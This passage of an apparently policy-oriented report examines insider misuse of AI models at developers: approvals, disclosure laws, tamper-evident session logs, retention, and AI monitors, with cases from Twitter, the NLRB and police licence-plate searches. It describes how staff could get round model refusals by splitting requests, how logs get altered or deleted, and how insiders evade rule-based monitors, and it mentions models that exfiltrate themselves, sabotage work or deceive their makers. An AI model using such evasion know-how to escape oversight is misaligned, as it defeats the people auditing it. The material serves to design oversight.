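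But the counts measure only how often staff searched, not how many of the remaining searches were improper or how many useful ones the new rules discouraged. Staff who searched out of habit were probably the easiest to stop. The reforms offer much less protection if the FBI's leaders want to search for information about a critic, because the approvers answer to them. In April 2024 an amendment that would have required a judge's warrant for most of these searches failed in the House of Representatives on a tied vote, 212 to 212.

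### The model as an approver

A public model already has a limited power to refuse its developer. Anthropic has published a constitution describing the values and behaviour that it trains its Claude models to adopt. The January 2026 version asks Claude to trust Anthropic more than customers or users, but to refuse if Anthropic asks for something seriously unethical. Claude should never help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The constitution compares Claude to the "many hands" that such seizures have always needed, and Forethought's argument about coups also starts from that need.

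Anthropic also tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from the company, so an executive who typed that she was acting for Anthropic should get little extra trust. Extra trust is meant for the company's official processes, which would not include a private project to unmask a journalist's sources.

Unlike a human approver, a model cannot be threatened with dismissal for refusing a request, but it may fail to refuse when it should. The executive could ask for the journalist's old articles, then about his relatives, then about his debts, and say she was checking for conflicts of interest. Each request might look harmless. Delaney and colleagues want developers to test whether their models reliably refuse clearly harmful instructions from authorised staff, and to report how easily staff could get round the refusals.

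A helpful-only model, by definition, has no such check. A company that gives someone a helpful-only version therefore removes the model as an approver, which is a good reason to require a second human one. Anthropic also says that its constitution applies to its mainline, general-access models, and that some models for specialised purposes do not fully fit it. Because the same company writes the constitution and trains the model, its leaders could order a version that refuses less. A model's refusal is therefore weakest against those leaders, whom human approvers also find hardest to refuse.

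### What the law makes developers disclose

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI all mention internal use. The first two have substantially the same text, though New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both laws require large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Developers must also review whether their safeguards are adequate before they use a model "extensively internally". Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively". According to Delaney and colleagues, the laws require a company to follow the framework it publishes but set no minimum standard for that framework.

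SB 53's definition of "catastrophic" excludes most of the misuse this report covers. It is limited to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition would cover an employee who used a helpful-only model to develop a biological weapon but not the executive, whom privacy law might still punish. SB 53 comes closer to addressing staff misconduct on theft, because a company's framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders as well as outsiders.

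The EU Code goes further, at least for the companies that have signed it. It defines the use of a model to include use by the developer. Signatories must tell the EU's AI Office how a model has been used and how they expect it to be used, and must protect against insider threats. The Code's examples are models that copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work. Like the American definition of insider risk, this wording mainly protects the organisation from its staff.

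Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what a developer must disclose about internal deployments. They propose that developers disclose roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are, the rules for staff, and the uses the company prohibits. One of their examples of a prohibited use is unsupervised access to customer data, which would cover part of what the executive did.

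Delaney and colleagues propose that developers report on insiders in a confidential annex for regulators, since a public account of the controls could help someone evade them. That is reasonable, but the public would have to rely on the regulator to read the annex critically. Delaney and colleagues also quote Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, in which the company admits that its security standard does not yet cover "sophisticated insiders".

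The reporting scheme that Delaney and colleagues propose also has a gap. It would not require a new report for minor changes, such as an updated system prompt (another name for system instructions). This would spare companies a lot of paperwork, because they revise these instructions constantly. But a change like the one xAI called unauthorised, made to a chatbot that millions of people were already using, would not by itself trigger a report to the regulator.

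## Keeping records the operator cannot quietly change

Approval rules help an investigator only if there is also a reliable record of what people then did. In the invented case, the head of security's team probably looks after the logs, and the head of security reports to the executive. She could get rid of the evidence without breaking into anything, by saying that old test data was taking up space and asking for its removal.

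A tamper-evident log is a good partial remedy. It is a record built so that anyone holding an earlier fingerprint of it can detect a later change or deletion. The method is inexpensive, and websites have depended on a version of it for years. But someone outside the operator has to hold the fingerprint, and the method cannot help with a session that the operator never recorded.

### What an entry should contain

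A useful log entry records the person, the account they used, the approval that covered the session, the model version and the system instructions. It also records the prompt (what the user typed), the output, the tool actions and the time. Tool actions are what the model did through other software, such as running searches, opening files or sending messages. One short prompt can set off hundreds of them, so a log of only prompts and outputs may miss most of what happened.

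Some of these fields look redundant but are needed in a dispute. The log needs both the person and the account because colleagues can share an account. It needs the exact model because a public model and its helpful-only version may have the same name inside the company, and the system instructions because different instructions can produce opposite answers to the same prompt. The approval needs its own reference because permissions change. In *Mandato* (2026), a design for AI agents that act under digitally signed permissions, each entry refers to the exact version of the permission in force and includes the result of every check against it.

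Suppose the executive had got access by claiming to run a safety test. The main entries for her eleven minutes might look like this:

| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 21:04:10 | 21:09:32 | 21:15:05 |
| Person | The executive, who used her own security key | As entry 1 | As entry 1 |
| Account | exec-07 | exec-07 | exec-07 |
| Approval | No. 212, from the head of security: test whether the model can compile personal files from public sources | No. 212 | No. 212 |
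| Model version | Unreleased model, helpful-only, build 3 | As entry 1 | As entry 1 |
| System instructions | Standard research set, version 14 | As entry 1 | As entry 1 |
| Prompt | Find this journalist's old articles, home address, relatives and debts | Check whether he is a customer, and summarise what he has asked our chatbot | Rank the employees most likely to be his sources |
| Tool actions | Ran 41 web searches; opened 6 property and court records | Searched the customer database for his email address; read 83 conversations | Opened the staff directory and two project lists |
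| Output | Nine-page file | One-page summary | Twelve names, with reasons |

The approval covers public sources, but entry 2 shows a search of the customer database. If the log left out the approval or the tool actions, the session could look like an ordinary test.

### How a later change becomes visible

The basic tool is a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. A common one, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash works as a fingerprint of the file.

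Storing a hash beside each entry is not enough to expose tampering. If an administrator changes "customer database" in entry 2 to "web search", the old hash no longer matches, but the administrator can calculate a new one and overwrite it.

A hash chain makes this harder, because each calculation includes the hash of the entry before:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel r_i)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $r_i$ is the current entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous hash, and the bars mean the computer joins the entry and the previous hash end to end before hashing them. The hash of entry 3 now depends on entry 2 as well, so an administrator who alters entry 2 must also recalculate the hashes of entry 3 and every later entry.

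An ordinary computer can recompute the hashes for a million entries in seconds, so somebody with full control of the log can rewrite the whole chain and keep it consistent. To make such a rewrite detectable, the operator regularly sends its latest hash to someone it does not control. A rewritten chain will no longer match that outside copy.

An edit made before the next deposit leaves no trace, because the outsider receives only the hash of the edited version. If the company deposits a hash at midnight, the executive has nearly three hours after her session to get the entries changed. A deposit every minute would leave her almost no time, and each hash is only 32 bytes.

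To check entry 2 in a hash chain, an auditor who holds only the latest hash needs data from every later entry. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this. The computer hashes every entry, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash is left. This last hash, the root, depends on every entry in the log, and the operator deposits it outside as the log's fingerprint.

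Suppose the log has 1,048,576 entries (2 to the power of 20), and the executive's three come first. The computer reaches the root after 20 rounds of pairing. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the company gives the auditor the entry and one neighbouring hash from each round. The auditor hashes entry 2, joins the result to the hash of entry 1 and hashes again, then joins that to the combined hash of entries 3 and 4, and so on. After 20 rounds the result should equal the root that the outsider already holds.

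The proof consists of 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. The auditor does not need to see the other million or so entries, and doubling the size of the log adds only one more hash. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for verifiable records of what AI agents do on a computer, cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof.

Merkle trees also allow a consistency proof, which shows that tonight's tree adds to last night's without changing it. This makes it hard for an operator to show inquirers different versions of the log, as long as the inquirers compare the roots they receive.

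These methods prove that nobody has changed the entries since the deposit, but not that the operator recorded everything or that its records were true. According to *Mandato*, an auditor can verify "completeness and integrity without trusting the operator", but completeness here can only mean that nobody has removed an entry from the log. If the executive used a copy of the model on a machine that keeps no log, the tree would pass every test and contain no record of her use.

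### Web certificates and AI sessions

The largest system of this kind protects web browsing. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate, a file in which a trusted company vouches that the site belongs to the bank. If that company makes a mistake or hackers break into it, an impostor can get a valid certificate in the bank's name. Under a scheme called Certificate Transparency, the issuers' certificates go into public logs organised as Merkle trees, where the bank can look for any it never requested. *Right to History* reports that the scheme now protects billions of certificates, and that engineers have built similar logs for encryption keys and software packages.

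The scheme works well partly because major browsers generally reject certificates without evidence of logging, so an unlogged certificate is almost useless. An AI operator could similarly set up its servers so that the model does not answer until the log has stored the entry. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) studies a mechanism close to this, including the overhead of making each record of a decision durable. The parallel is imperfect because millions of independent browsers enforce the certificate rule, whereas the AI operator would enforce its rule on itself.

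Certificates are also public, so thousands of strangers can inspect the logs. AI sessions contain private conversations and trade secrets, so the operator can safely release only their fingerprints, and the journalist could not look himself up in the log.

Researchers have recently proposed several ways to keep records that the operator cannot quietly change. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) deals with a funding agency that uses a model to help assess applications. The model runs in a sealed area of a processor, which signs a statement of what the agency loaded into it. An applicant can then check, without seeing the model, that the agency used the approved model, scoring criteria and prompt, that it assessed the file the applicant submitted, and that nobody altered the output afterwards.

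An AI laboratory could use the same method to prove to an inspector that a session ran on a particular helpful-only model with particular system instructions, without handing over either, but the proof would not show who requested the session.

Other designs are simpler. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) puts the steps of AI-assisted work into one hash chain, so that a reviewer can trace a conclusion back to its evidence. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) anchors its audit trails to a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, which avoids relying on a single custodian. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* describes its own software as a local evidence mechanism because it has no outside witnesses. An investigator who suspects an operator's leadership should ask about witnesses before the mathematics, since even a well-built log depends on the honesty of whoever runs it if nothing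 is deposited outside.

### Who holds the record, and who holds the fingerprint

The operator nearly always has to hold the full log, but it can keep the log away from the people it might incriminate. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit team that reports directly to the board and whose checks include whether logging captures the interactions it should. Such a team could run an unannounced session on a restricted model and see whether it appeared in the log. An outsider who holds only a fingerprint of the log cannot test its completeness this way. Gomez and colleagues warn that giving auditors access to logs and code improves their assurance but increases the risk of leaks. An audit team would also struggle if the board was involved in the misuse.

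When an operator uses another organisation's model or cloud service, the supplier may have its own records. The supplier has little reason to protect the operator's staff, though it may not want to lose the contract. It often already knows when sessions happen and how large they are, so it would learn little more from holding the fingerprints.

Regulators could demand regular deposits of the fingerprints from every large developer at almost no cost. A late or missing deposit would itself be a reason to ask questions. Holding the full records would be much riskier, because it would put private conversations from several companies in one place and attract hackers. But a regulator that holds only the fingerprints must still get the entries from the operator, which may require legal powers.

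A commercial timestamping service can also do this. *Mandato* envisages using one that qualifies under eIDAS, the EU regulation on electronic signatures and similar services, because the law then presumes that the timestamped record is intact. The operator would pay the service, but this would not create the conflict of interest that paying an investigator would, because the service receives only a hash that it cannot read and has no findings to soften. It is probably best to send the same hash to both a regulator and a timestamping service, because anyone hiding a change would then have to corrupt both.

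Government deployments are harder to monitor. When a model runs on a classified network, the logs stay on the government's machines and the supplier may see little or nothing of how officials use it. The supplier might not know whether officials were asking about a foreign army or a domestic critic. In that situation it cannot act as a check on misuse, even if the contract forbids that misuse.

A log's fingerprint can leave a classified network more safely than the log itself, since a 32-byte hash reveals nothing readable about the entries. The timing of deposits could still reveal a burst of activity during a crisis, so the network should send a fingerprint at fixed intervals whether or not anyone has used the model. If security officials let nothing out, the custodian needs to be a body with clearance, such as an inspector general (the internal watchdog of a US agency) or Britain's Investigatory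 Powers Commissioner.

The custodian must also be able to see the entries when they are needed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has been investigating how the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, handled sensitive data. The Daily Herald's *Agencies won’t hand over records for an investigation* reports that the agencies' reluctance to provide records has hampered the investigation for months.

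### How long to keep the records, and the cost to privacy

Investigations often start long after the misuse. Microsoft's search of the blogger's mailbox, for example, became public two years later. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) notes that regulators and research ethics boards expect to inspect an audit trail months or years after the event. A log that the company deletes after 90 days would help with careless misuse that a colleague spots the same week, but not with a case that starts from a former employee's testimony.

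Keeping everything for ever is also a bad idea. Staff ask internal models about their health, their divorces and how to complain about a manager. Someone like the head of security could search the log for the employee who had asked how to contact a regulator. Customers' conversations are even more sensitive, and the executive used a permanent store of them against the journalist. Reading the log should therefore create its own entry, under the same rules.

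An operator can keep less data by putting a hash of each prompt in the log and the text in a separate store, which it empties on a schedule. Deleting the text does not break the log's hash chain, and if anyone later produces a copy, an investigator can check it against the hash. *Mandato* recommends this as a way to hold less personal data, as EU law requires. The system should add a random value to each prompt before hashing it, because otherwise someone reading the log could guess likely prompts and see which hash matched. The length of an entry can also reveal something about its contents. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures* points out that in medicine a large record may indicate a scan or long clinical notes, and it proposes making all records the same size.

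Once the text is deleted, however, the hash proves only that something existed. I would keep the full text of sessions on helpful-only models for several years, along with every change to system instructions. These involve few people, who know that their work is sensitive, and the potential harm is large. For everyday staff use of the public model, keeping text for a few months and hashes for longer seems enough. In either case, a credible complaint should stop deletion immediately.

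### Missing records at Twitter

Peiter Zatko, a hacker known as Mudge, became Twitter's head of security after hackers attacked the platform in 2020. Twitter dismissed him in January 2022, and his disclosures to the US authorities became public that August. He said that after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, he had worried that an employee sympathetic to the rioters might tamper with the platform. He tried to restrict access to the production environment, the live systems that run the service, but could not. CNN (2022) quotes the disclosure: "All engineers had access. There was no logging of who went into the environment". He repeated the claim to the Senate, where he argued that foreign spies could work at Twitter without anyone noticing (Fortune, 2022).

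Twitter replied that it had fired Zatko for "ineffective leadership and poor performance", according to Malwarebytes' *Twitter security under scrutiny after former executive turns whistleblower*. It also told CNN that staff needed a business justification to enter the production environment. A dismissed executive has reasons to criticise his former employer, so Zatko's word is not conclusive. But a company can have a strict rule about who may enter a system and still keep no record of who did, so Twitter's statement about justification does not rebut his claim.

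His claims also have some support from an anonymous second whistleblower, who complained in October 2022 about GodMode, a tool that let engineers take over accounts. According to the complaint, as quoted by Bloomberg, Twitter could not log which engineers, if any, "use or abuse GodMode". Twitter did not respond to Bloomberg, and it was unclear whether the company had since fixed the problem. The same non-profit law firm, Whistleblower Aid, represented both whistleblowers, so their accounts may not be fully independent.

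Missing logs can also hurt an honest company. If both whistleblowers were right, and a politician had accused a Twitter engineer of reading his private messages, Twitter would have had no good way to show that the accusation was false.

### Missing records at the National Labor Relations Board

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) is a small US agency that handles disputes between employers and workers. Its files include confidential details of people trying to form unions. In April 2025 Daniel Berulis, who worked in its IT department, made a sworn declaration about DOGE. His lawyers sent it to the Senate in Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025). The case concerns access to a database, but its dispute over logs would be much the same for an AI model.

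Berulis says that on 3 March an assistant chief information officer told him to keep no logs or records of the accounts created for DOGE staff. He does not claim to have heard the order from DOGE itself. The accounts were to have "tenant owner" status, with more power over the agency's Microsoft cloud systems than its own chief information officer had. A tenant owner can hide logs, send them elsewhere or, in some applications, delete them. Berulis himself normally had to give a reason and get approval for privileged access, and could hold his highest role for an hour at most.

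Two days later he noticed that a large section of records about newly created network resources was missing and that a monitoring tool was switched off. He also saw a spike in data leaving the network and estimated that around 10 gigabytes had left. His colleagues could not retrieve the connection logs that might have shown what the data was. Later that month the agency's security chief decided to report the matter to the federal team that responds to cyber incidents, but in early April, Berulis says, instructions came down to drop the report.

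Berulis accepts that the missing logs make it "impossible to definitively prove" what data left the agency. According to his declaration, the agency also had poor tools for detecting insider threats and too many generic administrator accounts whose use nobody reviewed. Some of the gaps might be due to this neglect. But he says that a gap like the one he found should not occur in Microsoft's cloud outside a disaster.

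The Board denied all of this. Its spokesman, Tim Bearese, said in NPR's *A whistleblower’s disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025) that DOGE had neither requested nor received access, and that an internal investigation had "determined that no breach of agency systems occurred". The White House told NPR (2025) that the DOGE team had been "extremely public and transparent" in its work across the executive branch, "including the NLRB". The White House statement does not address the logs, and its reference to the NLRB seems at odds with the Board's claim that DOGE had not requested access.

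A year later the GAO published an audit, *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026). Board officials told the auditors that DOGE first contacted them on 15 April 2025, six weeks after the date Berulis gives for its arrival and one day after he signed his declaration. The audit covered 16 April to 25 July, when two DOGE staff were assigned to the Board. They never collected their laptops, and the GAO found no sign-ins to their accounts. The GAO left the earlier weeks to the Board's inspector general, so the audit's findings neither support nor contradict what Berulis says about March.

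The GAO also could not verify how much access the Board had given the two staff, because the Board had deleted their accounts on individual systems in August 2025, before the auditors asked to see them. beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026) reproduces a Wired article that concludes that the records of what DOGE accessed, and when, are gone. The GAO does not go that far, and its auditors did read the sign-in logs for the two staff's main network accounts, which the Board had kept.

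A tamper-evident log with hourly outside deposits would probably have settled the most basic disagreement, whether DOGE had accounts in March. Deleting an account would have added an entry to the log without erasing the one that recorded its creation. Switching off the logging would have stopped the deposits too, so an investigator could have dated the interruption to within an hour. Without such a log, the question is left to the inspector general. FedScoop's *National Labor Relations Board watchdog investigating DOGE, potential data breach* revealed the inspector general's investigation in May 2025, and it was still open in July 2026.

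## Searching the records for misuse

A complete, tamper-evident log is of little use if nobody reads it. The police department in Katy, Texas, had a log of every search its officers ran on a network of licence-plate cameras. Prosecutors allege that one officer used the network to track his ex-wife between November 2024 and April 2025. *Katy Police Department strengthens Flock oversight but has no records of audits* (Covering Katy News) reports that the department has no record of anyone auditing his searches before she complained in October 2025.

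AI operators could easily make the same mistake, since most of what their staff do with a model is dull and a long session takes far longer to read than a line about a number plate. They can look for misuse by having a person read a random sample of sessions, using software to flag sessions that meet fixed rules, or having an AI model read everything and flag what looks suspicious.

### Three ways to review a million sessions

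Suppose an operator's staff run 1,000,000 sessions in a year and ten of them are abusive. If a reviewer reads $n$ sessions chosen at random out of $N$, each abusive session has a chance of $1 - n/N$ of escaping. The chance of catching at least one of $m$ abusive sessions is therefore

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^m$$

A reviewer who reads 3,000 sessions has a 99.7% chance of missing any given abusive session, and only about a 3% chance of catching at least one of the ten. To have a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 259,000 sessions, more than a quarter of the log. At ten minutes each, that would take about 25 people a year.

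Random sampling is much better at measuring common problems than at finding rare ones. If a sample of 3,000 sessions contains no abuse, the operator can be about 95% confident that fewer than one session in 1,000 is abusive. But with a million sessions a year, a rate of one in 1,000 would still mean 1,000 abusive sessions. Its main advantage against a deliberate wrongdoer is that nobody can predict which sessions the reviewer will read.

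Rules are a cheaper way to search the records. Software could flag any session that continues after its approval expires, uses the emergency route, or searches repeatedly for the same living person. A rule that compared each tool action with the approval would have flagged the executive's session as soon as the model searched the customer database. However, rules catch only what their author thought of, and an insider who knows that the 20th search triggers a flag can stop at 19.

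An AI monitor, a model that reads the sessions, can detect patterns that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a series of harmless-looking requests that add up to a file on one person. Suppose that ten in a million sessions are abusive, and that the monitor catches 90% of the abusive sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. It would flag nine abusive sessions and about 1,000 innocent ones. Fewer than one in 100 flagged sessions would be abusive, because innocent sessions far outnumber abusive ones.

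One person could still check 1,000 alarms in about a month, which is far more realistic than reading 259,000 sessions. But a reviewer who has opened 300 false alarms in a row may not read the next one carefully. A second check could help. If it kept 90% of the real alarms and removed 98% of the false ones, it would leave 28 alarms, about eight of them real. It would do this well only if it made different mistakes from the first monitor, and a second copy of the same model would probably make similar ones.

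### Starting with the most sensitive access

The numbers improve greatly if the operator first separates out the sessions in which an insider could do the most harm. Suppose 2,000 of the million sessions involved a helpful-only model, customer data or model weights, and these included six of the ten abusive sessions. The table compares the methods, assuming that a person who reads an abusive session recognises the abuse.

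| Method | Sessions a person must read | Abusive sessions found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.03 |
| Random sample of 259,000 | 259,000 | 2.6 |
| AI monitor on all sessions | About 1,009 | 9 |
| Person reads every sensitive session | 2,000 | 6 |
| AI monitor on sensitive sessions only | About 7 | 5.4 |

The last row is too optimistic, because researchers who test helpful-only models routinely ask them for cyberattacks and poisons, so a monitor would probably raise false alarms much more often in this group. But even if it wrongly flagged 10% of the innocent sensitive sessions, a person would have to read only about 200 false alarms to find the five or so real cases of misuse, which is about a week's work.

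An operator could therefore have people read every sensitive session, or at least those that raise an alarm, and leave most of the rest to a monitor. It should also have people read a small random sample of all sessions. Otherwise staff would soon learn which sessions nobody reads, and the operator would not find out what its rules and monitor were missing.

### What the NSA's audits caught

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, has published an unusually clear account of how it found staff who misused its systems. In September 2013 the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) answered Senator Charles Grassley's question about deliberate misuse with a list of 12 cases that investigators had substantiated since the start of 2003. In most of them, an employee or soldier had looked up a partner, a former partner or someone they were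 dating.

Audits of the search records uncovered four of the 12 cases. In one, a member of the military searched for six of his former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access. Reviewers found the searches four days later, and he said he had wanted to practise.

Five cases came to light through the person's own admission or a polygraph (a lie-detector test). One man reported in 2011, before a polygraph, that he had looked up his girlfriend's phone number in 2004. In a separate case, an employee listened to the calls of several foreign women from about 1998 to 2003. Investigators learned of it because one of the women suspected him and told a colleague. The letter does not explain how the remaining two cases came to light.

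Six of the ten cases with a known origin were discovered without an audit, some years after the misuse. The audits evidently missed a lot of misuse, at least in the earlier years. Twelve cases in a decade is a small number for a large agency, but the list could include only people who had been caught or had confessed. An AI company that does not give its staff polygraphs would also lack one of the methods that uncovered these cases.

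### Police searches for licence plates

The American police cases of 2025 and 2026 are far more numerous. Flock Safety, the largest provider of licence-plate cameras in the United States, has more than 120,000 cameras that use image recognition to read the plates of passing cars. Officers can search for a plate number without a warrant to see where the car has been. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with, or accused of, misusing such systems. In 26 of the cases, investigators said that officers had spied on partners, former partners, those people's new partners or women they wanted to meet.

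The logs often contained obvious evidence of misuse. The police chief of Braselton, a small town in Georgia, had searched for the cars of his ex-girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times, often between midnight and four in the morning. He had told his ex-girlfriend that he had looked once, but she learned the truth from Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects search logs released under public records laws. Police arrested him in November 2025, and he died before his trial.

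Outsiders found many of the other cases too. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026) concludes that only a few of the dozens of cases it reviewed first came to light through internal investigations, and that most emerged after victims complained. The institute, a law firm that is suing two cities over their cameras, relies on press reports, which may not always explain how a department learned of the misuse. But its list includes at least five cases that surfaced after reporters noticed odd patterns in the logs or questioned a department. In Orange City, Florida, it was a colleague who noticed how often an officer was looking up his ex-girlfriend, according to 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People*.

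Once departments started to look, they found cases quickly. WVXU's *Sharonville Police officer charged with felony for misusing Flock* (2026) reports that a lieutenant in Sharonville, Ohio, admitted to 29 personal searches after learning that an audit had flagged them. Shapiro's *NC police officer allegedly used Flock license plate cameras* (2026) describes an audit in Mooresville, North Carolina, that found 31 searches by one officer. Georgia alone had at least 20 arrests over misuse of Flock by the end of July 2026, according to Reason's *Georgia Has Arrested At Least 20 Officials* (2026).

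Simple rules would have caught some of these people. Livingston found in *Tracking Flock use in a small county* that one sheriff's deputy had made 28% of the logged searches in Macon County, North Carolina. The county has since fired him for misusing the system, and state investigators are looking into his searches. A high total does not prove misuse, because one deputy may handle most of the vehicle cases, but anyone with the logs and a spreadsheet could have noticed his total and asked him about it.

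In April 2026 Flock introduced a tool that automatically scans searches for suspicious patterns, such as repeated searches for one vehicle or searches by off-duty officers. It was optional at first, but in August the company said it would require stronger safeguards, including automated monitoring, for every police customer by the end of the year. That month the tool flagged an officer in Shively, Kentucky. Scripps News' *Kentucky officer accused of using police cameras to track ex* reports that he had searched for his ex-girlfriend's cars 2,048 times between January and May, 241 of them while she had a protection order against him. Police arrested him the day after the alert.

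He had given drug investigations as the reason for his searches. A random sample of 3,000 from a million searches would almost certainly have included at least one of his 2,048, but a single search made for that reason would have looked like ordinary police work. The reviewer would have had to look up his other searches to notice the misuse. An operator that samples its AI sessions should also check the same user's other sessions, at least when the sampled session concerns a named person.

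Stated reasons are often even less informative. A Milwaukee officer gave only "investigation" as the reason for each of 179 searches, although department policy required a case number and a purpose, according to FOX6 News' *Milwaukee police officer charged in Flock camera misuse case*. One of the people he had searched for found the entries on Have I Been Flocked and told the police. Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Cop Used Flock Cameras to Track Romantic Partner* (2026) reports that Flock has since started to remove the officer's identity and the search details from these shared logs, so the same victim would not find those entries today.

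Residents of Appleton, Wisconsin, partly overcame this kind of redaction. Their police force had blacked out the officers' names, the plates and the reasons in its logs. NBC 26's *Group accuses Appleton police of misleading public over Flock data* describes how the residents matched some entries to fuller logs released by other forces, using the agency, time and number of networks searched. They identified five searches for which outside agencies had given immigration enforcement as the reason. This worked only because several organisations held copies of the same records and not all had redacted them.

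Nobody outside an AI company can search its session logs like this, so no reporter could notice that an executive ran a strange session at nine in the evening. Most of the ways police misuse was discovered would be unavailable, and discovery would depend on the company's own reviewers and what its staff chose to report.

Kiss 104 FM's *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (2026) reports that Atlanta's police department checked 115,578 searches and sent 79 of them, or 0.07%, for further investigation. At that rate, which is close to the 0.1% in the worked example, a review of a million AI sessions would produce about 680 cases to follow up. The department announced that the other 99.93% of searches had complied with its policy and training. Such an audit would be reassuring only if the auditors had checked the stated reasons against real case files, since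 all the Shively searches had an acceptable reason on paper.

Michael Soyfer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, told Reason that it would be "impossible to find all the misuse". In a lawsuit against San Jose, his firm says that data from the city's cameras was searched nearly 2.5 million times in six months. He wants the police to get a warrant before each search. At that volume, reviewers will mostly miss one-off misuse, but they have a better chance of catching stalkers, who tend to search hundreds of times. Even so, catching a stalker after 600 searches does little for the woman he has been following, which is a good reason to require approval beforehand for the most intrusive uses.

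### When the reviewers work for the person under review

The Braselton chief's ex-girlfriend asked The Washington Post, "who do you turn the chief of police in to?" Other senior officers have also been accused. In Creve Coeur, Illinois, the police chief allegedly used Flock to track his ex-wife and told other officers to do the same. He and his deputy, who also faced allegations, resigned. In Jerome County, Idaho, a prosecutor made a complaint against the sheriff, who then looked up his wife's car several times daily over the following weeks. He said he was checking the system's reliability, and the state's attorney general concluded that he could not prove the sheriff had committed a crime.

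The executive's claim to be running a safety test is much the same excuse. An independent reviewer could ask who commissioned the test and where the results went, but a reviewer who works for her may never ask.

Soyfer makes a similar objection to Flock's new tool. The company sells its system to police departments, so relying on the tool amounts to "leaving the police to police themselves". The Shively case shows that self-policing can work when the suspect is a patrol officer and the chief is honest, but it offers no protection if the chief runs the improper searches and the alerts go to his own office.

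An AI company's security team can reasonably review engineers and sales staff, but somebody else has to review executives and the security team itself. An internal audit team that reports to the board could do it, or an outside reviewer if board members might be involved. Alerts on senior people's accounts should go straight to that reviewer without passing through management. Nobody under review should be able to exempt an account or change what the monitor looks for, and any such change should be logged separately.

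If 20 executives each ran five sessions a month on restricted models or customer data, the reviewer could read all 100 sessions in about two working days.

The reviewers also need limits, because an alert could expose an employee who had asked a model how to contact a regulator. The operator should write down what counts as misuse and bar reviewers from passing on anything else.

### What AI companies say about monitoring their staff

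*AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies should at least log all internal use of their most advanced models, analyse the logs and follow up on anything worrying. The author fears that this use is largely unmonitored, and advises readers to assume that a company cannot see all of it unless the company says otherwise. The essay is mostly about models that deceive their makers, but the same logs would also record what people asked the models to do. The author also wants real-time controls that can interrupt a session. Such a control could have stopped the executive about five minutes in, when the model opened the customer database.

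Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as updated on 19 October 2026, sets a target of 1 January 2027 for what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. The company wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. The goal implies that Anthropic did not yet have complete records of this kind in October.

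The goal covers AI development, so it is unclear whether the system would detect an executive using a finished model to investigate a journalist, though elsewhere the roadmap lists dangerous use within Anthropic among the things the company wants to prevent. A separate goal, automated investigation of attacks, will start with possible cyberattacks on some of the company's products, so it mainly concerns customers.

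Anthropic also reports that it now signs all its internal token traffic, the small pieces of text that its models read and write. It did this while building a way to check that outputs came from a particular set of model weights. Such a check could help an investigator show that nobody had swapped the model or altered its output, but it would not reveal why someone had run the session.

The company redacted parts of the public roadmap, partly to keep attackers from learning too much about its protections. All full-time employees can read the full version, along with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management that helps choose the company's directors. An employee who wanted to misuse a model may therefore know more about the monitoring plans than the public. But the full version may not describe the monitor's rules in detail, and telling staff that someone reads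 the logs probably deters some of them from misuse.

The Trust could become a real outside check. Since April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) has allowed the Trust to request an external review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But those reports concentrate on catastrophic risks, so they could easily leave out misuse such as an executive's private file on a journalist.

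OpenAI has disclosed less about how it monitors its staff. Its reports of worrying behaviour by its models suggest that someone there reads at least some of the logs closely. But neither those reports nor its finding against the three researchers shows how many sessions the company logs, who reviews senior staff or how much its reviewers miss.

For misbehaving models, Delaney and colleagues propose that developers report what share of known bad behaviour an AI monitor catches and how often it raises false alarms, the two numbers that had to be invented for the worked example. For insiders, they ask whether the company logs all interactions and looks for unusual patterns in them. It would make sense to ask for the same two numbers there, since a company can truthfully say that it analyses its logs while catching almost no misuse.

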